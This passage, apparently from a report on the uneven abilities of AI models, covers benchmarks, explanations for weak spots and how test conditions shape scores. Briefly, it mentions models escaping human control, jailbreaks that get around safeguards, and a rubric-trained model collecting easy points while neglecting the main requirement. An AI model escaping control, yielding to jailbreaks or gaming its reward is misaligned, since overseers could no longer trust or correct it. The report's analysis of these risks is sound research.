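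Morris and colleagues discuss three ways to choose the tasks. A list of cognitive abilities is short and stable, but it may leave out skills that people don't have, and a model that scores well on it may not do well at real work. Practical skills such as coding and writing are easier for users to interpret, but there are thousands of them, so any short list is partly arbitrary. A list based on what people use AI for would be useful to policymakers, but it would change with the economy and always lag behind it.

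J depends as much on the choice of people as on the choice of tasks. The human AIME scores come from contest entrants, whom Morris and colleagues treat as experts, while the puzzle scores come from a more general group. If we compared the models with ordinary adults in mathematics too, the human average might be one problem out of 15, with a standard deviation of one. Gemini 2.5 Pro's z-score would then be about 12, which clipping would reduce to 3, and its J would rise from 1.50 to 2.01.

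### Does a jagged model pose more risk?

Morris and colleagues argue that jaggedness could make a model either more or less dangerous. A model with superhuman skill in coding or science but little awareness of context might pursue a narrow goal without anticipating the consequences, which raises the risk of accidents and misuse. But a very uneven model may be unable to carry out a complex plan without human help, so it might be less likely to escape human control than a more even one. They call for research on how their measures relate to real risks.

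They also recommend tracking the general floor of a model's abilities, because a task such as planning a biological attack requires reasoning, coding and specialist knowledge together. On this view, a rising floor is a warning sign even if J is falling. Treating a lower J as evidence of safety could be a serious mistake, because J falls when a dangerous model loses its last weakness.

The index also doesn't reflect which abilities are strong and which are weak. Morris and colleagues give the example of a model that is very good at cyberattacks and bad at resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around its safeguards). A model with those two scores swapped would have the same J but be much safer to release.

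## Rival explanations of the weak spots, from November 2025

An index of unevenness can show that a model is worse at reading clocks than at algebra, but not why. The remedy depends on the cause. A laboratory will build more training tasks if it thinks its model lacks practice, but will look for a different training method if it thinks the model learns badly.

Since November 2025, researchers and commentators have offered four main explanations for the models' weak spots. They blame what laboratories choose to train, how poorly models carry skills over to new tasks, mental functions that training leaves out, and the nature of the work. The explanations overlap, and some people hold more than one.

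### What laboratories can check and choose to train

Karpathy's *Verifiability*, from November 2025, compares AI with early computers. In the 1980s, the best predictor of whether a computer would take over a job was whether someone could write exact rules for it, as with typing or bookkeeping. Now a laboratory sets an objective and lets training find a network that meets it, so Karpathy thinks the better predictor is whether a machine can check the result. A model can practise a task if it can start again after each attempt, make many attempts efficiently and receive an automatic reward for each one. Otherwise it has to pick up the skill by imitation or as a side effect of learning something else.

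Launching a product fails on all three counts. A company can launch it only once, the results take months, and sales depend on many things besides the plan. Repairing real software, a task on which R1 improved little, fails only on speed, because the tests take a long time to run.

By April 2026, Karpathy (2026) had added a second condition, "labs care", in *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*. His example is that GPT-4 played chess much better than GPT-3.5, which some people took as a sign of general progress. Karpathy attributes much of the improvement to a large amount of chess data that OpenAI had added to the text-prediction stage of training. A program could always check a chess game, so checkability alone cannot explain why models improved when they did. But the example is only an anecdote, because it includes no comparison with a version of GPT-4 trained on less chess data.

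On this view, models will stay weak at tasks that laboratories have no reason to train them on, even easy ones. Karpathy mentions a leading model that could restructure 100,000 lines of code but advised a user who wanted to wash a car to walk to a car wash 50 metres away. He also finds that models write bloated, repetitive code and cannot simplify his small teaching program, perhaps because training includes no good reward for elegance. He sees nothing fundamental preventing laboratories from fixing this.

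The "labs care" explanation can account for almost any result after the fact. Whether a model is good or bad at something, we can suppose the reason is whether a laboratory trained it for that, and laboratories rarely publish enough about their training for anyone to check. Some abilities also appear without specific training. Stanford HAI describes tests of Google DeepMind's video generator Veo 3, covering more than 18,000 videos, in which it simulated buoyancy and solved mazes without having been trained on those tasks.

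### Practice that does not carry over

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, thinks the larger problem is how models learn. In Patel's interview *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, published on 25 November 2025, he said that models generalise "dramatically worse than people". He was puzzled that a model could do so well on hard tests and still keep repeating mistakes on a simple job. When asked to fix a bug, it introduces a second one, and when asked to fix the second, it brings back the first.

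Sutskever compares two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. He and Patel expect the second student to have the better career, because whatever made her learn so quickly should help with other work. Models are like an extreme version of the first student, since laboratories collect every contest problem they can find, generate variations and train on them all.

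Sutskever also agrees with much of Karpathy's account. Laboratories have teams that design training tasks, and he suspects that these teams often take ideas from the benchmarks where they want a new model to do well. But this would do little harm if skills carried over well. Patel asked why a model that is superhuman at programming contests should not also have better judgement about improving ordinary code. If the cause is a lack of training on judgement, a laboratory can add tasks that reward it. But if Sutskever is right that skills carry over poorly, the laboratory will have to keep adding tasks for one skill after another until someone finds a better way for models to learn.

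People may seem to learn faster than models only because evolution has already prepared them. Sutskever accepts this for sight and movement. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours partly because human vision is already so good. But mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared us, and people still learn them from far fewer examples than models need. He infers that people also have a better learning method. This inference is weaker than it looks, because mathematics may draw on much older abilities, such as language and a sense of space.

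Sutskever believes that some principle of machine learning could close the gap, and said he had opinions about it that he couldn't discuss. His company had raised $3 billion and was pursuing its own research ideas, so he had a stake in the claim that current methods fall short. In the interview he gave examples and analogies, but no measurements.

Needing a lot of practice and failing to apply it to new problems are separate weaknesses, and there is better evidence that models have the first. The AI proofs of long-open problems in 2026 are hard to reconcile with a strong claim that practice doesn't carry over, since no training set contained those proofs. They show that practice in mathematics can carry over to new mathematics, but not that it carries over to bookkeeping.

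### Functions that leave little trace in text

Mineault and colleagues attribute the weak spots to what they call cognitive dark matter, mental functions that shape human behaviour but are hard to infer from it. They list monitoring one's own thinking, switching strategies, learning throughout life, leaping to a new explanation, social and common-sense reasoning, and emotional intelligence. A published proof, for example, usually leaves out the dead ends and the moment its author noticed a mistake. Such texts therefore give a model far more examples of the results of these functions than of the functions at work.

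To illustrate this, they asked three leading models of late 2025, GPT-5.1 Thinking, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, to write a web application for practising chess endgames, with three positions in which the player can win in one move. They ran the request ten times with each model, and none could do it reliably. The models could program a board with draggable pieces, but they often filled it with invalid positions, such as one where it is White's turn and Black is already in check. In separate sessions, the coding agent Claude Code kept inventing positions even after being told repeatedly about the errors, although the chess software it had already loaded could have checked them.

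Mineault and colleagues see the example as a failure to monitor one's work and change strategy. But it fits the other explanations about as well. Although a program can easily check a chess position, Karpathy could reply that no laboratory had trained models for this task. Sutskever could reply that the models' skill in chess and programming had not carried over to a task that combines the two.

Their explanation is in fact close to Karpathy's, because they trace the missing functions to training data and not to the design of the models. The difference is that the data they want mostly do not exist. They propose three kinds:

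- estimates of people's hidden mental states, from psychological models fitted to large experiments
- records of people at work, such as eye movements or spoken thoughts
- brain recordings paired with behaviour

Small studies have improved audio and video models by training them on brain activity, but nobody knows how much of this data a leading model would need. Mineault and colleagues suggest about 500 hours of recordings as a first test.

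They also used a language model to sort 37 benchmarks, taken from the launch documents of three leading models, by the most advanced mental function each one tests. Very few tested the functions they consider neglected. One exception was ARC-AGI-2, the harder set of grid puzzles, which requires adapting to unfamiliar rules. Sorting by a language model is rough, but the result suggests that laboratories could miss these weaknesses if they relied on the benchmarks they report.

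Progress on the ARC-AGI puzzles is also the best evidence against the remedy that Mineault and colleagues propose, which requires large brain datasets. They cite the ARC-AGI series to show that models lack flexibility, but models had nearly mastered its first version by the time of GPT-5.2 Pro. The datasets have not been built, so the models must have improved in some other way.

Memory is a stronger example of a missing function. *The Shape of AI*, from Ethan Mollick's newsletter One Useful Thing, calls memory a weak spot that has barely improved, even though GPT-5.2 was much better than GPT-5 overall. Using a model does not normally change its network, so the model keeps what it learns in one session only if the software saves notes for the next. Mollick adds that a system works only as well as its worst component. An assistant that excelled at every part of a job but forgot each correction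 by the next morning would still need constant supervision.

### When the difficulty lies in the work

Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, focuses on the tasks more than the models. In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, a talk from October 2025 that she posted the following month, she agrees that some tasks are hard to check. Planning a child's summer, for example, means fitting together camps, dates, reviews and friends' plans. This takes no great intellect, but it is hard to say what a program should reward.

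She adds that much of the information a job requires may never have been written down. One of her colleagues manages research grants, which involves several awkward university websites and partly outdated guidance. The colleague also has to know who can approve an exception and whether to email or call them. A programmer's code, by contrast, is already text that a model can read.

An agent that serves the public may also meet customers or hackers who want to trick it, whereas a scientist's AI assistant works with a cooperative user. Finally, some work is physical, or goes better for someone who can visit a site or handle equipment. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan adds that agents do better where mistakes have minor consequences. A research tool only writes a report, which its reader can correct, whereas a shopping agent can spend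 money on the wrong thing.

Toner expects AI to gain abilities at very different times, and thinks forecasters should pay more attention to the order. She does not claim that any of them are beyond AI.

One of her own examples doesn't fit the explanation well. When Anthropic had Claude run a small shop for its staff, someone offered $100 for drinks that cost $15, and Claude replied only that it would consider the offer. The model had all the information it needed, and the offer was in its favour.

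People also lack context when they start a job. The contractors who repaired METR's software, for example, took far longer than its maintainers. New employees catch up by learning as they work, so missing context is a lasting problem mainly for a worker who cannot learn on the job. This makes Toner's explanation similar to the one about missing functions. An employer could also reduce the problem by writing down more of the context.

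### What each explanation predicts

More examples of failure won't help us choose between these explanations, because nearly every failure fits several of them. The explanations differ more clearly on what should happen when a laboratory changes a model's training.

| Explanation | Tasks the laboratory trains on | Related tasks it leaves out | What would make models more even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training emphasis | Improve quickly if a program can check them | Improve little | More training tasks and data |
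| Weak generalisation | Improve after enormous practice | Improve much less than a person would | A better way to learn |
| Missing functions | Improve until they require memory or self-monitoring | Fail at the same points | Training on how people think, or lasting memory |
| Nature of the work | Improve in a tidy practice version | Still fail where context is missing or people interfere | Better access to information and faster feedback |

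The explanations in the first two rows are hard to tell apart because both predict large gains on trained tasks and small gains elsewhere. They differ mainly on whether a broad enough set of training tasks would eventually cover the gaps. To separate them, we would need to know exactly what a laboratory had trained a model on, then test the model on tasks increasingly unlike its training tasks.

### Computer use improves in about a year

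OSWorld tests agents with 369 tasks on ordinary computers, such as handling files or moving information between programs. Computer science students solve about 72% of them and typically take two minutes per task. Stanford HAI reports that the best agents' success rate rose from roughly 12% to 66.3% in about a year. Claude Opus 4.5 achieved the higher score, which closed nine-tenths of the gap with the students. On WebArena, which tests agents on realistic websites, the best score rose from about 15% in 2023 to 74.3% in early 2026, compared with 78.2% for people.

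This is strong evidence that a large weakness can be temporary. Models had seemed badly suited to operating a computer because it involves cluttered screens and precise clicks, while programming problems come as neat text. The rise also fits the training explanation. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel describes a supply chain of companies that build practice environments where models learn to navigate a browser or make financial models in Excel.

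But the scores aren't enough to identify what caused the improvement, because models also became better at vision and general reasoning, and developers improved the software around them. A laboratory could settle the question by training two copies of a model, only one of them on computer-use tasks, and publishing both scores.

The scores also don't count against Sutskever's view, because he expects heavy practice to raise performance on the practised task. A better test would give the same agents a program that no practice environment had imitated. Sutskever would have a good case if an agent that had mastered common office software needed hundreds of attempts to learn another spreadsheet program, but not if it learned as quickly as an office worker.

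OSWorld is also a poor test of missing memory, because a two-minute task requires hardly any. On τ-bench, an agent has to talk with a customer, follow company rules and use several tools. A program can often check the outcome by looking at the database, and companies have obvious reasons to want this skill, yet no leading model scored above 71% in early 2026. This counts against the training explanation, but the scores come from one point in time, so they don't show whether models were stuck there or improving quickly.

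### Taking the hacking material out

Removing training data is a more direct test. In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro after removing cyberattack material from its training to limit misuse. According to The Next Web, this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%.

Removing the material doubled K3.1 Pro's failures, from 9.5% of the test to 19%. This supports Karpathy's claim that a laboratory's choice of data shapes what a model is good at. It is stronger evidence than his chess example because it compares K3.1 Pro with and without the material.

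Most of the ability remained, though. The new model led its predecessor by 57.5 points with the material that Moonshot removed and by 48 points without it. That material cannot explain the 48-point lead, so skills from other training must have carried over to hacking. This counts against the idea that models are good only at what a laboratory has specifically taught them.

It is less certain how far those skills had to transfer. Breaking into a computer system relies heavily on understanding code, so a model that practises finding and fixing bugs has already learned much of what it needs. Sutskever could accept the result and still doubt that practice at programming would help a model plan an event. The filtering may also have missed relevant texts. The comparison has little bearing on explanations based on missing functions or missing context, because a hacking test has a clear goal and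 supplies what the agent needs.

Other models made similar gains. Stanford HAI reports that the best success rate on Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level security tasks, rose from 15% in 2024 to 93%, the steepest improvement of any agent benchmark it covers. These tasks are easy to check and close to programming, so both the training explanation and ordinary carry-over from programming would predict fast progress on them.

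### Faster progress, measured mostly where answers are checkable

An April 2026 study by Epoch AI found that progress on three of four measures sped up when reasoning models arrived. Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure's history, from steady to accelerating growth, and tested each curve by fitting it to the earlier results and predicting the next six months.

Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, fitted all three measures best (the general index, METR's time horizon and a combined index of mathematics tests). Reasoning models started with a jump and then improved about two to three times as fast as the others. Several other accelerating curves fitted individual measures nearly as well, so the exact rate is uncertain.

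Epoch AI cautions that the faster trend may not extend to work that is harder to check, because laboratories had targeted mathematics and programming, the areas these measures focus on. The study also can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because models began to write out their reasoning and use more computing time per answer over the same few months.

WeirdML, the measure that did not accelerate, helps separate the two parts of Karpathy's explanation, checkability and laboratories' attention. A program scores it by measuring how accurately the submitted code classifies data, so it is as checkable as the other measures. Epoch AI suggests that it did not accelerate because laboratories had not trained for its unusual conditions. If so, laboratories' attention matters as well as checkability. This is weak evidence because the record from before reasoning models is short.

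To test the caution properly, researchers would need a long series of results on work that people have to judge. The Remote Labor Index is the obvious candidate, but it began a year after o1, so it has no trend from before o1 to compare against.

### Rewarding work without an answer key

If models are weak at some tasks because the results are hard to check, laboratories can try to make more work checkable. Karpathy thinks almost everything can be made verifiable to some extent, and suggests having a council of language models judge writing. DeepSeek had already trained R1 partly on scores from models that predict human preferences.

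A rubric gives the judge more to go on than a general impression. An expert writes a list of requirements for each task, and a model marks each one as met or not. In the simplest version, the reward is a weighted share of the requirements:

r = (w_1 × c_1 + … + w_m × c_m) / (w_1 + … + w_m)

Here c_k is 1 if the work meets requirement k and 0 if it does not, and w_k is the importance of that requirement. Suppose there are four equally important requirements, and a model makes four attempts that meet one, two, two and three of them. A pass-or-fail check would give all four zero, and the model would learn nothing. The rubric gives them 0.25, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.75, so training can favour the best attempt even though it does not meet every requirement.

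With such partial credit, a model may learn to collect the easy points and neglect the most important requirement. The judge can also be too lenient, as the Center for AI Safety's judge was with freelance projects.

*The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) describes an environment that Surge AI built for both training and testing with rubrics. It simulates an online shop for computer parts, where agents work in customer support. People with customer support experience wrote the tasks, and a language model graded the results against detailed, human-written rubrics. In December 2025 the best model, GPT-5.2, failed about 40% of the 150 tasks.

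Weaker models often got basic steps wrong, for example by searching for a customer whose ID was "gold" instead of customers with gold membership. Others planned correctly but did not adapt. Three models searched for the brand "Vortex Labs", which the database spelled as one word, and reported that the shop did not sell it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 noticed that the empty result was odd and tried other searches.

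The strongest models mostly failed to draw conclusions that a person would find obvious. In one task, GPT-5 had to pick out requests that belonged under "returns". One customer wanted a refund for something her son had bought without permission, and mentioned that the package had arrived. GPT-5 found the message but did not infer that the customer would have to send the goods back. In another case, a customer ended a question about graphics cards by giving the name on her account, and GPT-5 treated this as a request to change the name.

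Even common sense can be checked once an expert has written the right conclusion into a rubric, so a laboratory could train a model on thousands of such cases. But a rubric covers only what its author anticipated, and it is not yet known whether a model trained this way would make sensible inferences in a different business. Ritchie and colleagues measured the weakness in existing models but did not test this remedy. They found that Amazon's Nova 2 Pro was much better than its predecessor, and suggest that targeted training can fix the more basic failures.

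Another approach is to give a model feedback before it finishes its work. In the usual method, as Sutskever describes it, a model may take thousands of steps and learn nothing until the result is graded. A value function estimates how well the work is going along the way, much as a chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong. Patel suggested that such estimates may be too hard to learn for long chains of reasoning, where a wrong start can still lead to a right answer. Sutskever expects them to work, but mainly to save time and computing. He says a model could learn the same things without them, only more slowly, so they would not fix poor generalisation.

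Laboratories can also reward correct intermediate steps. Mineault and colleagues say this has improved mathematical reasoning, but that nobody knows the correct steps for most other work.

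## How much of the gap came from the way models were tested, from June 2025

All of these remedies assume that the model lacks something. A low score can also come from the test, which may, for example, allow too little time, discard the model's working, or include an unsolvable problem.

### Apple's puzzles

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), a June 2025 paper from Apple, tested reasoning models on four puzzles that can be made larger without changing their rules. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never place a larger disk on a smaller one. A tower of n disks takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, which is 31 for 5 disks, 255 for 8 and 1,023 for 10. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless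 their own agent is there too. The other two puzzles involve swapping rows of checkers and restacking blocks.

Apple tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models, with and without reasoning, on puzzles of different sizes. Reasoning did not help on the smallest puzzles and sometimes made results worse. It helped on medium-sized ones, but beyond a certain size every model's accuracy fell to almost zero. Near that point the reasoning models also began to write less, although they had most of their token budget left. Including the solution method in the prompt did not help.

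Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches may be running into fundamental barriers to general reasoning. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus took the results as more evidence that these models cannot reason reliably beyond their training data.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply drafted largely by Claude Opus, blamed the models' reported failures on the experiment. The most damaging point was that Apple had marked models as failing River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs, which have no solution if the boat holds three people. Lawsen also calculated that a Hanoi solution needs about ten tokens per move, so Apple's limit of 64,000 tokens allows a full solution for 12 disks but not for 13. When Lawsen instead asked for a short program that prints the moves, several models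 solved the 15-disk puzzle with very high accuracy, though in a small number of trials.

Apple then revised its paper, dropping the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. Most of the collapse remained. Models began to fail at 7 or 8 disks, although listing the 255 moves needed for 8 disks uses only about 4% of the token limit. With 8 disks, the first wrong move typically came at around move 40. Lawsen concedes that the collapse starts well before the limit, and suggests that models cut their answers short, since some wrote that they were stopping to avoid a very long list. Stopping early could explain an unfinished answer, but it doesn't explain a wrong move at around move 40.

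Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the length explanation by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. It still began to fail at about 8 disks. On solvable River Crossing puzzles, however, it did well even with 100 pairs and a boat for four. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work. It found puzzles with a boat for two easy, although the models Apple tested had collapsed on one with just three pairs. That collapse therefore seems to have been a weakness of particular models, not of all reasoning models.

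The remaining evidence supports a narrower conclusion than Apple's. Models in mid-2025 could write a program to solve the Tower of Hanoi, but they could not work through the same method themselves for a few hundred moves without a mistake.

Different software can get around this weakness. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that solved the puzzle for 20 disks, which takes more than a million moves. It gives each move to a fresh copy of the model, discards responses that show signs of trouble, and keeps asking until one answer is k votes ahead. If the right answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, the chance that the vote goes wrong is:

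1 / (1 + (p / (1 − p))^k)

A model that is right 99% of the time would soon make an error on its own. With k = 4, the vote would go wrong only about once in 96 million moves, so the system would have about a 99% chance of making a million moves without an error. This calculation assumes that errors are independent, and the method works only because people had already divided the job into tiny steps with clear answers.

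### More tokens and more attempts

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured how much a more generous test helps. They work mainly at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and used up to 12 models and seven benchmarks. They changed the usual test in three ways:

- They raised the token budget to between 5 million and 100 million tokens per attempt.
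- They used compaction, which replaces the older part of a long session with a summary so that the model can continue.
- They let the model submit up to 999 answers, with or without telling it whether each was right.

The table gives average gains, in points, for six models on the five main benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Gain from larger budget | Gain from resubmitting |
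|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| TerminalBench (work at a command line) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |
| HealthBench Hard (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 |

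The two gains overlap, so we cannot add them. Nor can we tell how much compaction contributed, because McFadyen and colleagues used it throughout.

The small gains in software are unsurprising, since testers already allow large budgets there. HealthBench's usual budget is tiny, yet a budget hundreds of times larger made almost no difference. The models may have lacked medical knowledge, or the scaffold or grading model may have hidden an improvement. On these figures, more computing would widen the gap between mathematics and medicine, but the mathematics result is uncertain because it rests on 12 problems and varied greatly between models.

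In two further tests of hacking skills, more tokens mostly kept helping. On a set of 71 short challenges, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. On a simulated attack with 32 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped improving at a score near the bottom of the scale, and Claude Mythos Preview at one near the top. Extra tokens can therefore stop helping either because a task is too hard for the model or because little of it is left to solve.

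The gains from resubmitting should be treated with more caution, because a task counted as solved if any submission was right. On HealthBench, models often gave a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25.2 points when the model was told whether each answer was right, but only 9.3 when it was not. A programmer with a good set of tests can provide that feedback, unlike someone who asks a question because they do not know the answer.

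Newer models generally made better use of a large budget. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, stopped improving early, while later ones mostly kept improving. A test with a small fixed budget may therefore understate the newest models' abilities the most.

Long reasoning can also run into timeouts and technical errors. *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 solved 81 of 300 logic puzzles at its highest reasoning setting, compared with one when it used no reasoning. But at the highest setting, 35% of requests failed before an answer arrived. The model's success rate was 27% across all requests and about 42% among those that returned an answer. Without interruptions, the rate could be lower than 42% if the hardest puzzles caused most of the timeouts.

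### The best of many runs and one user's run

Combining several models can also raise a score. For *The Capability Frontier* (2026), Fowler, Smith and colleagues ran 21 models ten times on each question in 16 benchmarks, most of them about programming. The researchers work mainly at Martian, which develops software for choosing between models, so they have a stake in the result.

| What counts as a success | Average score | Average cut in errors |
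|---|---|---|
| The benchmark's best single model gets it right in an ordinary run | 82.4% | – |
| The best model for that particular question gets it right in an ordinary run | 88.8% | 54% |
| At least one of 21 models gets it right, with one try each | 91.7% | 66% |
| At least one of 21 models gets it right, with ten tries each | 95.2% | 82% |

The second row requires knowing in advance which model suits each question. The last two require a perfect judge that picks out the right answer for free. Even with free judging, the final row costs an average of $9.34 per question, about 55 times as much as the best single model.

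According to the paper's subtitle, benchmarks miss 82% of model performance, but the average score rose by only 12.8 points. The 82% is the percentage drop in errors on each benchmark, averaged across benchmarks, so a rise from 97.4% to 100% on an easy programming test counts as a 100% drop. Averaging the scores first gives a 73% drop in errors.

A perfect judge also picks answers that are right by luck. GPQA Diamond gives four possible answers to each question, so at least one of 21 random guesses would be right 99.8% of the time. The combined score of 100% on that benchmark is therefore almost no evidence of what the models know.

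Fowler and colleagues do correct for another kind of luck, which comes from picking the best-scoring model for each question. If 21 models each had a 50% chance of answering a question correctly and tried it ten times, the most successful would typically get about eight right and look much better than the rest. They estimate how much this luck inflates the best model's score on each question and subtract that amount. In their data, the correction made little difference to accuracy.

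The result in the second row still shows that models often fail on different questions, so part of each model's unevenness is specific to that model. But a person who asks one model once gets that model's ordinary success rate. They can approach the higher figures only if they can make many attempts and recognise a right answer, as with code that has thorough tests.

### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

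ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026 and described in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), is the best example for separating models' abilities from the effects of test conditions. Earlier versions used fixed puzzles, but this one uses small turn-based games on a 64 by 64 grid with up to 16 colours. The player can press a few keys, undo a move or select a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player has to discover both by trying things. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

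ARC Prize gave each game to ten members of the public and kept it only if at least two finished all its levels. Its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games means that each game can be solved by some people, not that a typical person can solve them all.

The score depends on how many actions a player needs:

S = (h / a)²

Here a is the number of actions the model took to finish the level, and h is roughly the median number for people who finished it. A model that takes twice as many actions as h scores 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. A model that takes fewer actions than h scores slightly more than 100%, up to a cap. Reasoning between moves does not count as an action.

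Later levels carry more weight. In a game with five levels, the weights run from 1 to 5, and the weighted total is divided by 15. A model that finished only the first level of every game, using four times as many actions as people did, would score 1/15 × 1/16, or about 0.4%. In March, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 barely got past the introductory levels, scoring 0.50%, 0.40% and 0.20%.

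The models had trouble with more than reading the grid. In one game, Opus 4.6 scored 0% by itself and 97.1% with a harness that researchers had built after studying a few of the public games. In another game, it scored 0% with or without the harness. ARC Prize concluded that such harnesses contain their designers' knowledge of particular games, and kept them off its official leaderboard.

### The dispute over discarded reasoning

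In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. ARC Prize had read 160 runs and found recurring mistakes, which The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* presented as the explanation for the low scores.

A different explanation emerged in August for at least one model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had scored 7.8% on the official ARC-AGI-3 test, compared with 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action. OpenAI ran the model through its own interface, which kept the reasoning and summarised older material, and reported a higher score than Opus 5's. ARC Prize replied that it tested all models the same way, without any company's special settings,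 to keep comparisons fair.

ARC Prize now reports results from two set-ups. In the standard one, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes for itself. In the adapted one, it can also use features its developer designed for long sessions, such as keeping its hidden reasoning between moves.

| Model (2026) | Standard set-up | Adapted set-up |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (March) | 0.2% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 7.8% | Above 30%, in OpenAI's own test |
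| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 79% | 97.7% |

The November scores for the standard set-up come from Mowshowitz's reviews of the two models, and the other November scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*. The 97.7% for Fable 5.2 appears to be from the adapted set-up. Fable 5.2 leads in one column and GPT-6.2 Astra in the other, so even the ranking depends on the set-up.

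On the standard set-up, the scores of OpenAI's models rose from 0.2% in March to 70.3% in November, a gain of 70 points that came from newer models. Switching GPT-6.2 Astra to the adapted set-up added the last 30 points. The split would differ if we changed the set-up first, because the gain from the adapted set-up varies by model. It added at least 22 points to GPT-5.6 Sol's score and 37 to GPT-6 Astra's, but could add no more than 30 to GPT-6.2 Astra's, which was already 70.3%.

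The adapted set-up scored higher without using more computing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the best standard run cost about $26,000 and the best adapted run about $19,000. Reasoning effort also mattered much less once the model could keep its reasoning. At low effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% on the standard set-up and 98.0% on the adapted one. In an adapted run at maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

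### Telling a poor test from a real weakness

Researchers use the term "elicitation" for the prompts, tools and computing power that bring out what a model can do. An elicitation gap is the part of a model's shortfall on a test that better elicitation would remove. The cases above suggest a rule for identifying this gap.

An elicitation gap is any gain in the same model's performance that comes from changing only general features of the set-up, such as time, memory or tools. The gain is measured on tasks the model has not seen, with one final answer for each. If the model still fails after several reasonable changes, the failure counts as a real weakness, but only provisionally, because somebody may find a better set-up. Gains from help that contains part of the solution do not count. Such help includes a strategy from someone who has studied the task, feedback that an answer is wrong, and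 an answer key used to pick the best of many attempts.

By this rule, GPT-6 Astra had an elicitation gap of 37 points, because the model was the same, the added features were general, and the games were private. The 97.1% that Opus 4.6 scored in one game does not count, because people had designed the harness around similar games. Opus 4.6's failure in the other game looks like a real weakness, although nobody has published a score for the model with its reasoning kept between moves. The March models were also weaker in general, since later models did far better on the standard set-up.

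The 30-point difference between GPT-6.2 Astra's two scores is an elicitation gap if we want to know whether the model can learn an unfamiliar game. But it also shows a real weakness in working from its own notes after losing its reasoning, and ARC Prize thinks a future general intelligence should manage without the extra help. The higher score is more relevant to someone using the model through software that keeps its reasoning.

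The rule does not show why the newer models improved. ARC Prize believes that earlier models had trained, by accident or design, on many puzzles like those in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. Gemini 3, for example, used the puzzles' standard numbering of colours although its prompt did not mention it. A laboratory could likewise generate thousands of practice games, because a program can check whether a player has won. ARC Prize deliberately made the private games different from the public ones, which makes such practice less useful but does not rule it out. The games also have fixed rules and a definite end, so a perfect score does not show that a model can do a job whose goal is open to dispute.

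## Consistency on easy and repeated tasks, 2026

A perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 shows what a model can do under good conditions, and a best-of-many score shows what it can do at least once. But people who use a model for routine work usually need it to succeed every time.

### All attempts or any attempt

Pass@k, the measure from the dispute over reinforcement learning, counts a task as solved if at least one of k attempts is right. Pass^k counts it only if all k attempts are right. If each independent attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, then:

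pass^k = p^k

A benchmark's pass^k is the average of this figure over its tasks. Extra attempts can only raise pass@k and lower pass^k.

Two models can both average 97% even if one has a 3% chance of failing each task and the other always fails the same 3% of tasks and always passes the rest.

| | Failures occur at random | The same tasks always fail |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 97% | 97% |
| At least one success in eight (pass@8) | almost 100% | 97% |
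| Eight successes in eight (pass^8) | 78% | 97% |

These are the two extremes. Any other model with an average of 97% has a pass^8 somewhere between 78% and 97%.

If failures occur at random, the user can ask three times and take the majority answer. This cuts the error rate from 3% to about 0.3% and raises the chance of eight right answers in a row to 98%. Voting works only where answers are easy to compare and repeating the task does no harm, so an agent that issues refunds would need a different safeguard. If the same tasks always fail, voting doesn't help, and those tasks have to go to a person.

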